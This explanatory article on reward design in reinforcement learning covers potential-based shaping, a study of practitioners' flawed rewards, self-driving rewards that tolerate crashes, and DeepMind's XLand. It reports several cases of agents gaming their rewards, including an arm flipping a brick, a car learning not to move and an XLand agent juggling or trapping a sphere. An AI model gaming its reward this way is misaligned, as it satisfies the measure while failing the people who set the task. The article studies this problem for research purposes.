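| A to B | +1 | 1 − 0 = +1 |
| B to C | +1 | 2 − 1 = +1 |
| C to A | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Whole lap | +2 | 0 |

The same thing happens with discounting. At γ = 0.99, the three rewards are 0.99, 0.98 and −2, and their discounted sum is still exactly zero. Over any path of n steps, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

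γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

so the total depends only on where the agent starts and ends, and on how long it takes. When an attempt can end, the potential must be zero in every final state, as Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, explain. The shaping total is then −Φ(s₀) for every completed attempt, whatever the agent did. Circling earns nothing, and riding straight to the goal earns about 9.8 from the goal reward.

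The theorem states that a policy is optimal with the shaping reward if and only if it is optimal without it. To see why, let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected return available after action a in state s. Klassen derives the corresponding value with shaping:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted amount is the same for every action in a given state, so the best action stays the best. The same amount is also subtracted from the value of every policy in that state, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

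*Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that any added reward without the potential form may produce a suboptimal policy unless the designer makes further assumptions about the environment. The brick-stacking reward lacks this form because the arm earns at least 0.25 at every step while it holds the brick. Stacking can still earn more in total because it gives at least twice as much reward per step as any earlier stage. With potential-based shaping, an arm that gained reward by flipping the brick would have lost that gain by the end of the attempt.

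Even a safe shaping reward may not help much. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that this kind of shaping produces the same learning updates as starting the agent with certain estimates of how good its actions are. A poor Φ therefore has the same effect as poor starting estimates, which the agent can correct through experience but may waste time correcting. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, on a humanoid robot, potential-based shaping made learning only marginally faster than ordinary shaping, although it was much less sensitive to the size of the rewards.

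The designer still has to find a useful Φ for each task. The ideal Φ would be the highest return available from each state, but finding that would already solve most of the problem. For a grid in which moves succeed 80 percent of the time, Klassen's slides use the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. When the agent must also collect flags in order, Φ must also depend on how many flags it has collected.

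The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the original reward describes the intended task. If that reward checks only whether the brick's bottom face is high enough, flipping the brick is already an optimal policy, and potential-based shaping will preserve it.

### Robot rewards in 2026

The brick experiment dates from a time when researchers often trained such skills from scratch. Many now start with a vision-language-action model, which has learned from human demonstrations to turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They then improve it with reinforcement learning. According to *DenseReward* (2026), these methods often use only a sparse reward, given at the end of an attempt if it succeeds.

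On real robots, a program may have to recognise success from images. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) cites HIL-SERL, a training system that uses a small neural network to classify the result as success or failure. This classifier replaces hand-written geometry like the stacking box, but it can still reward the wrong result if it makes an error.

Most dense rewards still rely on manual engineering, though, according to *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and *Dream2Reward* (2026) calls reward design "a central bottleneck" in robot manipulation. In simulation, engineers can still compute the reward from exact positions that a real robot wouldn't know, then transfer the trained policy to a physical machine.

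Newer methods try to learn the progress signal or to have language models write it as code. *DenseReward* trains a model to score progress and identify particular kinds of failure from the instruction and recent images. *Dream2Reward* learns from successful demonstrations what change should come next, while *RARM* (2026) compares images with a single reference demonstration. These approaches could save designers from choosing new boxes and weights for every object. But models that score images can also get a scene wrong, and Zhou and colleagues warn that without further training, these models often give rewards that don't match real progress.

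Müller and Kudenko use the 1999 theorem to make such mistakes less harmful. A person describes the goal in about a sentence, and a small vision-language model compares pairs of images to judge which is closer to it. A second model learns Φ from these judgements. In their simulated tasks, reaching the goal earns 1, and they keep Φ below 0.9 so that the final step still brings a positive reward. The method sped up learning even though the small model's judgements were often less accurate than a large one's. Errors in Φ can slow learning, but they don't change which policy is best. The method still needs a correct reward of 1 for success, which the simulator provides.

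## How well specialists write rewards: an experiment and a review of self-driving research

The published brick-stacking reward is one finished design, so it doesn't show how often designers get such rewards wrong. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed 30 people writing rewards for a much simpler task. They also surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the previous year, and 22 had refined their latest one by trial and error.

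### Four numbers for a hungry agent

The task is set in a simulated world called Hungry-Thirsty, a 4-by-4 grid with some walls. Food is in one corner and water in another. At each step, the agent can move in one of four directions, eat, or drink. It is hungry unless it ate in the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and isn't thirsty. Drinking ends its thirst, which then returns with a probability of 10 percent at each step. An attempt lasts 200 steps, and the aim is to be hungry for as few of them as possible.

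A reward for this world consists of four numbers. The middle column below shows the success check, which counts the steps without hunger. The last column shows one participant's reward.

| Agent's condition | Success check | Participant's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The participants came from four US research universities. Seventeen were doctoral students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. All had done research involving reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. In a one-hour session, each chose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, and trained at least three agents. They received $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best results. The first 12 participants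 had a 6-by-6 grid, which the researchers shrank for the rest after seeing them struggle.

Every available algorithm could learn from the success check alone, but 97 percent of the participants shaped their rewards anyway. They tried about four different rewards on average. Even so, 53 percent submitted a reward that was wrong for at least one layout of the food and water, meaning that the best policy under that reward did worse on the success check than the best policy for the check itself. Booth and colleagues calculated these policies by planning, so poor learning can't explain the failures. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were correct when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were correct when they were in opposite corners.

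The reward in the table fails in the second case. Ignoring discounting, an agent that stays at the water and drinks whenever it gets thirsty earns about 0.45 per step. Going back and forth between the food and the water earns about 0.62 if they are three steps apart, but only about 0.38 if they are nine steps apart, because the agent spends so long walking back thirsty. At nine steps, the best policy is therefore to stay at the water and never eat. The same participant said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could have this effect.

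Most of the errors had the same cause. Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent of participants chose reward values by judging how good each condition was, for example by giving the best one 1 and the worst one −1. Only about 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time. Being hungry but not thirsty is a reasonable second or third best, but an agent can stay in that condition almost indefinitely and keep collecting its reward.

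### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward can also be correct and still work with only some learning algorithms. Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfitted* if it does better than an alternative in the setting where the designer tested it but worse across a wider range of settings. They retrained the participants' rewards with standard versions of three algorithms. Twenty-two people had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68 percent) had rejected a reward that did clearly better than their submitted one with at least one of the three algorithms. One participant rejected a reward that produced about 138,000 steps without hunger in a million-step training run and submitted one that produced about 1,000.

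That measure probably overstates the problem. If someone rejected three rewards, testing each with three algorithms gives nine chances for a rejected reward to beat the chosen one. When Booth and colleagues compared averages over all three algorithms, the figure fell to 11 of 24, or 46 percent.

They also ran experiments without participants, training agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranking the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of rewards keeps its order, −1 if every pair reverses, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, which means only about 54 pairs in 100 kept their order.

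Some of this is unsurprising, because a new discount factor can change which policy is best. But the learning rate, which controls how strongly each experience changes the agent's estimates, does not affect which policy is best, and changing it gave a tau of only 0.11. Booth and colleagues also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards written by participants. The highest tau was 0.25, between PPO and A2C, and the other five comparisons fell between −0.08 and 0.13. For PPO and A2C, the success check itself was the best reward.

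In an initial test, one of the 107 rewards led to about 232,000 steps without hunger with a third algorithm, DDQN, but only 107 with A2C. The gap narrowed in a larger repeat, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000. *CaRL* (2025) describes a similar case in driving research. When an agent was trained on a shaped reward with batches of 1,024 examples, it learned not to drive at all on many routes, because standing still in a good position earned enough reward to make up for the lack of speed.

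### The optimal reward problem

An older theory explains why a designer might deliberately give an agent a reward that differs from the real goal. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, distinguish the objective reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the agent's reward, which guides its behaviour. If θ stands for the numbers that define the agent's reward, the *optimal reward problem* is to find

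θ* = arg max U(θ)

where U(θ) is the average objective reward per step, over the long run, when the agent pursues the reward defined by θ. An agent with unlimited ability to learn and plan can simply use the objective reward. A limited agent may achieve more of the objective by pursuing something else.

One example is a simulated bird in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The objective reward is 1 for each worm. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and food is never more than six steps away. A bird that plans six steps ahead gains nothing from a different reward. But to a bird that plans only three steps ahead, every move looks equally good when the worm is five steps away.

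Adding a reward for visiting places the bird hasn't been to recently solves this. With suitable weights on these additions, birds that planned three to five steps ahead eventually ate as many worms as those that planned six. In another experiment, the birds planned with a map that left out the walls. The right reward could compensate even for this, although learning took more than ten times as long.

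The best reward therefore depends on the agent as well as the task. A designer who replaces a bird that plans three steps ahead with one that plans six no longer needs the bonus for exploring. In Hungry-Thirsty, the agents' limits come from their algorithms and the length of training, but changing the agent can still mean changing the reward. A designer with 100 tasks may have to retune up to 100 rewards after switching algorithms.

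This work can be automated, though. Sorg and colleagues present an algorithm that adjusts θ as the agent acts, to increase the objective reward it earns. Booth and colleagues similarly advise practitioners to define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. Both proposals require a correct objective reward, which the researchers supplied in Hungry-Thirsty.

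### Rewards for self-driving cars

Real driving has no agreed test of success. A good drive has to balance progress, safety, the law, fuel use, passenger comfort and other goals. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals. They examined ten closely and wrote to the authors for missing details. Knox, Allievi and Peter Stone also worked on the Hungry-Thirsty study, so the two projects share a point of view as well as a conclusion.

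The review proposes eight "sanity checks" for a reward function. The first five look for definite flaws, and the last three are warnings.

| Check | What the review found |
| --- | --- |
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping. None of the 8 examined closely gave a guarantee that it was safe |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards preferred crashing halfway to staying parked |
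| Does it tolerate too much risk? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager would cause |
| Can the agent exploit a loophole? | No disastrous cases, but one car learned to stay in the middle of the track |
| Does it leave out something important? | All 10 did |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | No figure given |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
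| Does the paper describe the problem fully? | 1 of 10 did |

The shaping rewards included penalties for changing lanes, leaving the centre of the lane and turning the steering wheel. These penalties are usually sensible, but a car may have to change lanes to avoid a pedestrian. Unlike potential-based shaping, they can change which policy is best.

To test how a reward ranks outcomes, Knox and colleagues calculated the total reward for a car that stays parked and for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. For one early reward from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, they assumed a 1 km route. Staying parked earned 0 points, and the drive that crashed earned 501, because the car gained 1 point for each metre of progress and lost only 0.00002 points for total damage. Arriving safely still earned the most, at 1,003.

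### How many crashes a reward accepts

A reward can rank these three outcomes correctly and still accept far too much risk. Suppose a car crashes on a fraction p of its trips and completes the rest. The reward is indifferent between sending it out and leaving it parked when

p·G(crash) + (1 − p)·G(success) = G(parked)

where G is the total reward for an outcome. Solving for p gives

p = (G(success) − G(parked)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

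As an invented example, let a crash earn −100, a successful trip 10 and staying parked 0. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected reward when the probability of a crash is p = 10/110 = 1/11. Driving has the higher expected reward whenever fewer than one trip in 11 ends in a crash, even though the penalty for a crash is ten times the reward for a successful trip. To lower the limit to one trip in 100,000, the designer would have to set the reward for a crash at about −1,000,000.

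Only two of the nine rewards ranked a crash below staying parked. One of them, for crossing an intersection, gave 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each fifth of a second. With a time limit of 20 seconds, staying parked earned −1. Knox and colleagues estimated 0.8 for a successful crossing and −10.1 for a crash. By the formula, driving and staying parked earn the same on average when the probability of a crash is p = 1.8/10.9, or about 0.165. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on nearly one crossing in six, or once every 0.11 km.

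The other reward, for driving through a crowd, was the most cautious of the nine, yet it allowed about one collision per kilometre. That is about 2,000 times the rate Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17, which they calculated by multiplying that age group's collision rate by 37.

These figures describe the rewards, and a trained car may drive more safely than its reward requires. Every crash lowers the total for the intersection reward, so a car that can avoid crashes earns more by doing so. The flaw matters most when the car can't drive safely, such as in thick fog, and has to choose between a dangerous trip and no trip. The calculations also ignore discounting and rely on estimated routes and speeds, although changing these assumptions is unlikely to close a 2,000-fold gap. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say real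 safety standards shouldn't apply to it.

Researchers also have a practical reason to keep crash penalties mild. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so if the penalty for each crash is a million points, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. They hadn't tested this for driving and leave it to future research.

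They also found it hard to write a better reward themselves. A natural measure of progress is the fraction of the route completed, but it gives the same score to a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start. Most people would much prefer the second taxi. Another suggestion is to convert every outcome into money, using figures such as the $11.6 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life in 2020. The terms would then share a unit, but somebody would still have to decide what to include and how much each thing is worth.

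More recent work has kept many of the same terms. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists deviation from the centre of the lane among the most frequently used, along with speed control and collision penalties. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still penalises lane deviation. But some researchers have moved towards simpler rewards. *CaRL* multiplies the share of the route completed in each step by penalties for lesser faults such as speeding, and treats a collision as a major infraction.

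### Checking a reward against a person's ranking

The crash test compares a reward's ranking of behaviour with one that almost anyone would accept. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of comparison into a score. A person ranks some examples of behaviour, and Kendall's tau measures how well the reward's ranking agrees with the person's.

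In the driving example, the reward is 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a crash has an average reward of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. A person would probably prefer staying parked. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, for a score of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

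Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. When the practitioners saw only the rewards and a ranking of 12 examples, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time, and 55 percent of the practitioners did no better than chance. When they also saw the score, they picked the better reward 93 percent of the time. The study was small, and the researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the known success check. A real expert would have to rank examples for each task, and the study didn't count that time.

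### Treating rewards as evidence

Other methods accept that people will write imperfect rewards and try to infer what they meant. Fixing a reward for one environment often makes it fail in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) presents a method that lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and then infers a common one.

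Suppose a robot arm must keep away from people and vases. One room contains a vase but no person, and another contains a person but no vase. The designer's reward for the first room is not a reliable guide to how the arm should behave around people, and the reward for the second is not a reliable guide to how it should behave around vases. A single reward that explains the desired behaviour in both rooms has to cover people and vases.

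The inference assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work where they test them. In symbols, the probability that a designer with true reward r* writes the reward r̃ for environment M is proportional to

exp(β·V)

V is the true reward that an agent would earn in M by maximising r̃, and β measures how reliable the designer is. When there are several environments, the method multiplies these probabilities, combines the product with any prior beliefs about r*, and plans using the average of the resulting rewards.

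Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on a grid and 60 people on a simulated robot arm. The method took participants on average 51.4 percent less time than writing one reward for all the environments. In new environments, the resulting plans lost 69.8 percent less true reward relative to the best possible plan. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features, and it largely disappeared when every environment contained all of them. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

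The participants, who came from an online work platform, had an easier job than a real designer. The researchers showed them the path the agent should take, and the participants only had to move sliders that set the weights of features somebody else had chosen. The study therefore shows that dividing up the tuning can help, but it doesn't test whether people can decide what the robot should do or which features matter.

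Inverse reward design, an earlier method by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, applies the same assumption to surroundings the designer forgot. Their test world, Lavaland, has only dirt, grass and target squares during training, and the designer's reward leaves lava out. Any penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the written reward is no evidence that lava is harmless. The agent considers many rewards that fit the evidence and chooses a path that does well even under the worst of them. When lava appeared in the test maps, this agent mostly avoided it, while an agent that took the written reward literally often drove into it.

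This method could help with some of the errors in Hungry-Thirsty. If a participant had tested the reward in the table only with food and water close together, the method would treat it as evidence that the agent should go back and forth between them, which is also the right behavior when they are far apart. But five of the 30 participants submitted rewards that failed even in the easy layouts, which would be misleading evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' mistakes is simple and doesn't allow for systematic errors. The habit of rating each condition separately is a systematic error.

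### When the task itself is new

Both methods assume that the task stays the same while the surroundings change. If a designer writes one reward for shelving cups and another for wiping tables, there may be no common reward behind them to infer. A robot could still learn general preferences from old tasks and use them in new ones, which would save work and prevent some accidents. For example, the robot arm's rewards concerned its distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table, and all but the table would also matter when it repots a fern.

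Rewards for shelving cups contain no information about how a well-potted fern should look. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their cautious agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and would stay away from "a giant pot of gold" just as it does from lava. The agent would probably leave a fern alone too. The method also needs a set of possible true rewards that includes something close to the right one, much as a goal-conditioned reward needs a suitable goal space.

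Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect agents will need to ask their designers follow-up questions. A robot that did this could learn to repot ferns, but only because someone told it what they wanted after the task came up.

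## A fixed vocabulary for millions of tasks: DeepMind's XLand

A designer who can't write a reward for every task can write parts of rewards and let a program assemble them. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Their simulated 3D world, XLand, has four hand-written relations, such as one object being near another, and a rule for combining them. A program used these to generate hundreds of thousands of games, each with its own rewards.

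### From relations to rewards

An XLand world is a walled landscape of floors at different heights, some connected by ramps. It contains cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours, and up to three players. The players see the world in first person and can pick up objects. Each has a gadget that either freezes an object in place for five seconds or removes an object or player for three. A game lasts two minutes, or 900 steps.

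An *atomic predicate* is a statement about the current state that is either true or false, such as "the purple sphere is near the yellow cube". The four relations produce 212 of them:

| Relation | When it is true | Predicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| near | Two things are at most 1 metre apart | 54 |
| see | A player has something in view, or nothing blocks the line from an object to something else | 74 |
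| on | An object or player touches a floor of a given colour | 66 |
| hold | A player is holding an object | 18 |

These totals come from nine objects, two players and six floor colours. (The paper's text mentions five colours, but its list of predicates contains six.)

A goal consists of one or more options, and each option is a set of predicates that must all be true. "Not" can precede any predicate. One possible goal is:

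(I hold the purple sphere AND I am near the yellow sphere) OR (the black pyramid is on the orange floor)

The reward follows automatically. If φ is 1 for a true predicate and 0 for a false one, the reward in state s is

r(s) = max over options of [min over the option's predicates of φ(s)]

Suppose the agent holds the purple sphere far from the yellow one, while the black pyramid is on the orange floor. The first option gives min(1, 0) = 0 and the second gives 1, so the reward is max(0, 1) = 1. The agent earns 1 for each step on which its goal is satisfied, up to 900 per game. It receives the goal as an input, so the reward is goal-conditioned.

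A small vocabulary goes a long way. With 100 predicates, the number of ways to choose three that must all be true is

(100 × 99 × 98) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 161,700

With all 212 predicates there are 1,565,620 such goals, and allowing "not" before each part multiplies this by eight, to about 12.5 million. Stooke and colleagues report more than 10¹⁸ goals with three options of three predicates each. The brick-stacking reward took about 22 design decisions and covered one task, whereas in XLand, adding one predicate to a list of 100 creates 4,950 new three-part goals.

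Each player in a game has a goal. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is see(me, opponent) and the hider's is not(see(opponent, me)). Randomly generated games are rarely this good, and the players' interests in them are almost never completely opposed. The designers therefore wrote a search procedure that edits a random game until it is about as competitive and balanced as they want. Although they no longer had to write each reward, they still had to decide what kinds of game were worth playing.

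### Choosing tasks the agent can learn from

An untrained agent would learn nothing from most of these tasks, because it would never earn a reward. Others are so easy that it would have nothing left to learn. XLand's training system therefore tests each task on the agent before using it:

1. A program proposes a task, which consists of a world, a game and policies for the other players. It rejects any world or game reserved for testing.
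2. The agent plays the task ten times, and so does a control policy that acts at random.
3. The system rejects the task if the agent already does well. One possible setting excludes any task on which the agent scored more than 450 in at least one of its ten attempts.
4. It also rejects the task if the agent doesn't reliably beat random play, which suggests that the task is still too hard. A strict setting requires a lead of at least 2 points in all ten attempts.
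5. Finally, it rejects the task if random play is good enough, for example if the control policy averages 5 points or more.

The right thresholds change as the agent improves, so the system trains several agents at once, each with its own thresholds. It sometimes replaces an agent with a copy of a better one and slightly alters the copy's thresholds. Training ran for five generations, and each generation after the first began by partly imitating the best agent from the previous one. In a separate experiment, removing only the task selection reduced performance by about 65 percent.

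The first two generations also needed a different reward. An agent that happens to satisfy its goal can lose reward by touching anything, which discourages it from exploring. Stooke and colleagues replaced the ordinary reward r_t with

|r_t − r_{t−1}|

This rewards the agent for satisfying the goal, then undoing it, then satisfying it again. The agents learned to earn some reward on 91 percent of the test tasks, though often not much. The last three generations used the ordinary reward and learned to satisfy their goals for longer. So the designers still had to adjust the reward to help the agents learn, but one adjustment worked for every goal in the vocabulary.

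### Results on unfamiliar games

According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), the final generation of agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, or 3.4 million different tasks in total. Each agent experienced 200 billion steps, or about 845 years of play at normal speed.

The main test had 11,746 tasks, set in games and worlds that were not used in training. The best agent earned a reward on 95 percent of them. Stooke and colleagues examined the rest and concluded that people couldn't have solved them either. Most required the agent to make an opponent hold something or stand on a certain floor, and in one, a physics bug had put the object out of reach. The program had generated valid rewards for impossible tasks because the formula doesn't include a check for whether a goal is achievable.

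An agent needs only one successful step out of 900 to earn a reward. A stricter measure expresses the agent's score on each game as a percentage of the best that a mix of trained agents could achieve. The final agent's median was 112 percent, and it scored at least 82 percent on about nine tasks in ten. A score of 100 percent may still be well short of perfect play, since it only means matching those other agents.

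The researchers also made 42 tasks by hand, including capture the flag and several that required building a ramp. The agent averaged 585 points out of a possible 900, but never earned a reward on six of the tasks. In one, it had to lead a player who was following it to a particular floor. In another, it had to cross a chasm, but it fell in and couldn't get out, and the training worlds had no inescapable pits. The agent learned to do an easier version of the first of these tasks consistently after another 100 million steps of training on it, which took about 30 minutes of computing.

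A hand-made task called Stop Rolling shows that a composed reward can still reinforce unintended behavior. A purple sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent has to keep it from reaching the bottom without holding it. The goal is met when the sphere is not on the red floor and the agent is not holding it. A fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning rewards while it was in the air. The final agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, often trapping it against a wall for the rest of the game.

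This kind of failure can't really happen in the generated games, because nobody had an aim beyond the formula itself. If a program randomly chooses "the black pyramid is near the yellow sphere", satisfying that formula is the whole task. The formula can fail to match the task only when a person wants something and has to express it in XLand's vocabulary.

### Hidden rules and human players

DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced XLand 2.0, a version with less predictable worlds, and an agent called the Adaptive Agent, or AdA. The new worlds have "production rules", which turn some objects into others. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. The designers could hide a whole rule from the agent, or just an object in the rules or the relation that triggers a rule.

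Because the rules are hidden, the agent has to experiment. It attempts each task several times, for 10 to 40 seconds at a time, and keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts. Unlike the 2021 agent's policy, AdA also receives its previous reward as an input, so it can tell whether an experiment worked. *Human-Timescale Adaptation*, the project's website, describes four tasks that look identical to AdA at first and differ only in their hidden rules, so no fixed plan could work for all four.

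The new version allows more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The main single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, which combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. As in 2021, selecting tasks near the limit of the agent's ability worked much better than choosing them at random.

The researchers compared AdA with people on 30 hand-made tasks that it hadn't seen in training. Both improved with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the human players'. Thirteen attempts take less than nine minutes, even at the maximum length. This fairly compares how fast they adapted to a new task, but AdA had first trained for the equivalent of more than 400 years in worlds of the same kind. The human players also reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

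People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand. AdA could solve some tasks that people couldn't, probably because those tasks required precise control.

Production rules make it harder to work out how to reach a goal. But each goal is still a combination of predicates, and the reward still depends on whether that combination is true.

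### Many goals from one goal space

POET, an algorithm that Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, generates new terrains instead of new goals. It evolves obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and trains a walker on each, but the reward for moving forward stays the same. Stooke and colleagues used a similar process to produce some of their worlds. They gave an agent a single fixed goal, to be near a yellow object, and kept altering the landscape. They added a new world to the training set if the agent succeeded in at least one of 100 attempts but fewer than half. One reward is enough for this because the task is always to get somewhere, whatever the terrain.

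XLand varies the goals too, but they all come from one goal space, so it is at most a first-order problem in the terms of Sigaud and colleagues. Their definition requires new items forever, and XLand's goals would eventually run out because their vocabulary and length are limited. This will never matter in practice, since an agent that plays 700,000 games sees only a tiny fraction of XLand's two-player games, which number more than 10³⁷.

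How much the goals differ matters more than how many there are. When Stooke and colleagues reserved games for testing, they treated two games as the same if they differed only in the colours of the objects. Ignoring shapes as well would leave far fewer new goals, and ignoring everything but relations would leave only combinations of the same four relations. DeepMind acknowledged this, describing the learning process as "potentially open-ended" but limited by what the environment and the agent's network could express.

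DeepMind's defence is that the goals only had to be varied enough to produce general behaviour. The agents learned to experiment when they didn't know what to do, for instance by rearranging objects until they reached a rewarding state. With a little further training on difficult hand-made tasks, they usually did much better than agents trained from scratch. In the 2023 experiments, a more direct test, agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the gap was wider for larger agents. This is good evidence that breadth helps, but the larger pool had more worlds as well as more games, so the result doesn't show how much the extra goals contributed.

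All of this evidence comes from XLand, however, where no goal outside the vocabulary can be set or rewarded. For example, the agent can't be given the goal of fetching a slab, because none of the 212 predicates refers to slabs. Yet in one hand-made task, it threw a slab against a ledge, froze it in place and climbed it like a ramp.

Stooke and colleagues say they could easily expand the vocabulary. This is true for slabs, since adding three coloured slabs to the existing relations would create 102 new predicates. Other gaps need new relations. The simulator tracks how fast each object moves, but no predicate refers to speed. A goal also can't require the agent to put a cube on the red floor before the blue one, because the reward depends only on the current state. In each case, someone has to notice what is missing and write the code for it, unless a language model can write it.

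As in the brick-stacking experiment, the relations are also cheap to check only because the simulator knows where everything is.

### XLand's descendants

XLand-MiniGrid, which Nikulin and colleagues introduced in 2024, moves the same idea to a flat grid. Thousands of copies can run at once on a single graphics processor, so this kind of research becomes much cheaper. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which the agent isn't told its goal and has to infer it from what it sees and from a single reward at the end of a successful attempt. The goals still come from a fixed list. Because the simulator has the goal and rules of every task, it can work out the steps of a solution, which the paper's method turns into text for the agent to learn from. This gives the agent more guidance without anyone writing a new reward.

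*ARM-FM* (2025) uses 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks to test rewards that AI models generate in stages. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), the agent trains first on goals it sets itself. The paper's benchmark tasks have 70 kinds of object but only 13 types of goal, such as holding an object or placing it at a certain position.

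## Agents that set and reward their own goals

XLand can't reward its agent for fetching a slab, because its designers left slabs out of the vocabulary. An agent that set its own goals and judged whether it had reached them wouldn't need anyone to extend the vocabulary. Colas and colleagues call such an agent *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". Sigaud and colleagues prefer this approach.

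An autotelic agent acts in a Markov decision process without a reward function. The process has states, actions and transitions, but no outcome counts as a success until the agent picks a goal.

### A goal that includes its reward

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair:

g = (z_g, R_g)

Here z_g is a compact description of the goal, such as a set of coordinates, an image or a sentence. R_g is a *goal-achievement function*, which measures progress towards the goal. The agent can't learn from the description without this function. R_g can be a distance rule like the one Dhakan and colleagues wrote if the goal is a set of coordinates, but it has to be a classifier that outputs whether the sentence is true if the goal is a sentence.

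Suppose a robot is learning to push a cup along a table. Its learning loop has six steps:

1. The robot observes the table and picks a goal, such as moving the cup to the 30 cm mark.
2. It acts, using a policy that takes the goal as an input, and stores what happens in its memory.
3. It draws some past experience from memory and relabels it with goals that it happened to reach. If the cup stopped at 20 cm, the attempt failed as a push to 30 cm but succeeded as a push to 20 cm.
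4. Its own reward function scores the relabelled experience.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses these scores to improve the policy.
6. The robot may also revise how it describes goals, how it rewards them and how it picks the next one.

Relabelling makes sparse rewards much easier to learn from, because every attempt ends somewhere and so reaches some goal. But the agent must be able to compute the reward for a goal it wasn't pursuing at the time, which an ordinary agent can't do because it only receives rewards from outside.

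Few agents carry out all of the sixth step. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even when engineers have fixed the goal space and the rewards. Their example is Agent57, a game-playing program that starts each attempt by choosing how to weigh the game's score against a bonus for exploring. Its creators described this as a kind of reward shaping. The same program counts as autotelic if we treat the chosen weight as a goal and the choosing mechanism as part of the agent.

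Autotelic agents use *competence-based* intrinsic motivation, which concerns control and rewards an agent for reaching goals it has set itself, such as putting the cup at the 30 cm mark. The other kind of intrinsic motivation is *knowledge-based*. It concerns prediction, so an agent earns rewards for novelty, surprise or better predictions. For example, a robot earns a reward when it knocks the cup off the table and didn't expect the crash. Researchers mostly use knowledge-based motivation to help an agent explore when the reward for its assigned task is sparse. It doesn't require the agent to have goals, and it can hold the agent's attention on something it will never control, like a flickering lamp.

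### Choosing what to practise

An agent with thousands of possible goals would waste most of its time if it practised them all equally. One remedy is to practise where skill is changing, which researchers call *learning progress*. Suppose the robot compares its recent success rates with earlier ones:

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Learning progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
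| Push the cup to a mark | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Touch the cup | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Put the cup on a shelf out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot practises pushing because it has little left to learn about touching the cup and no amount of practice will help it reach the shelf.

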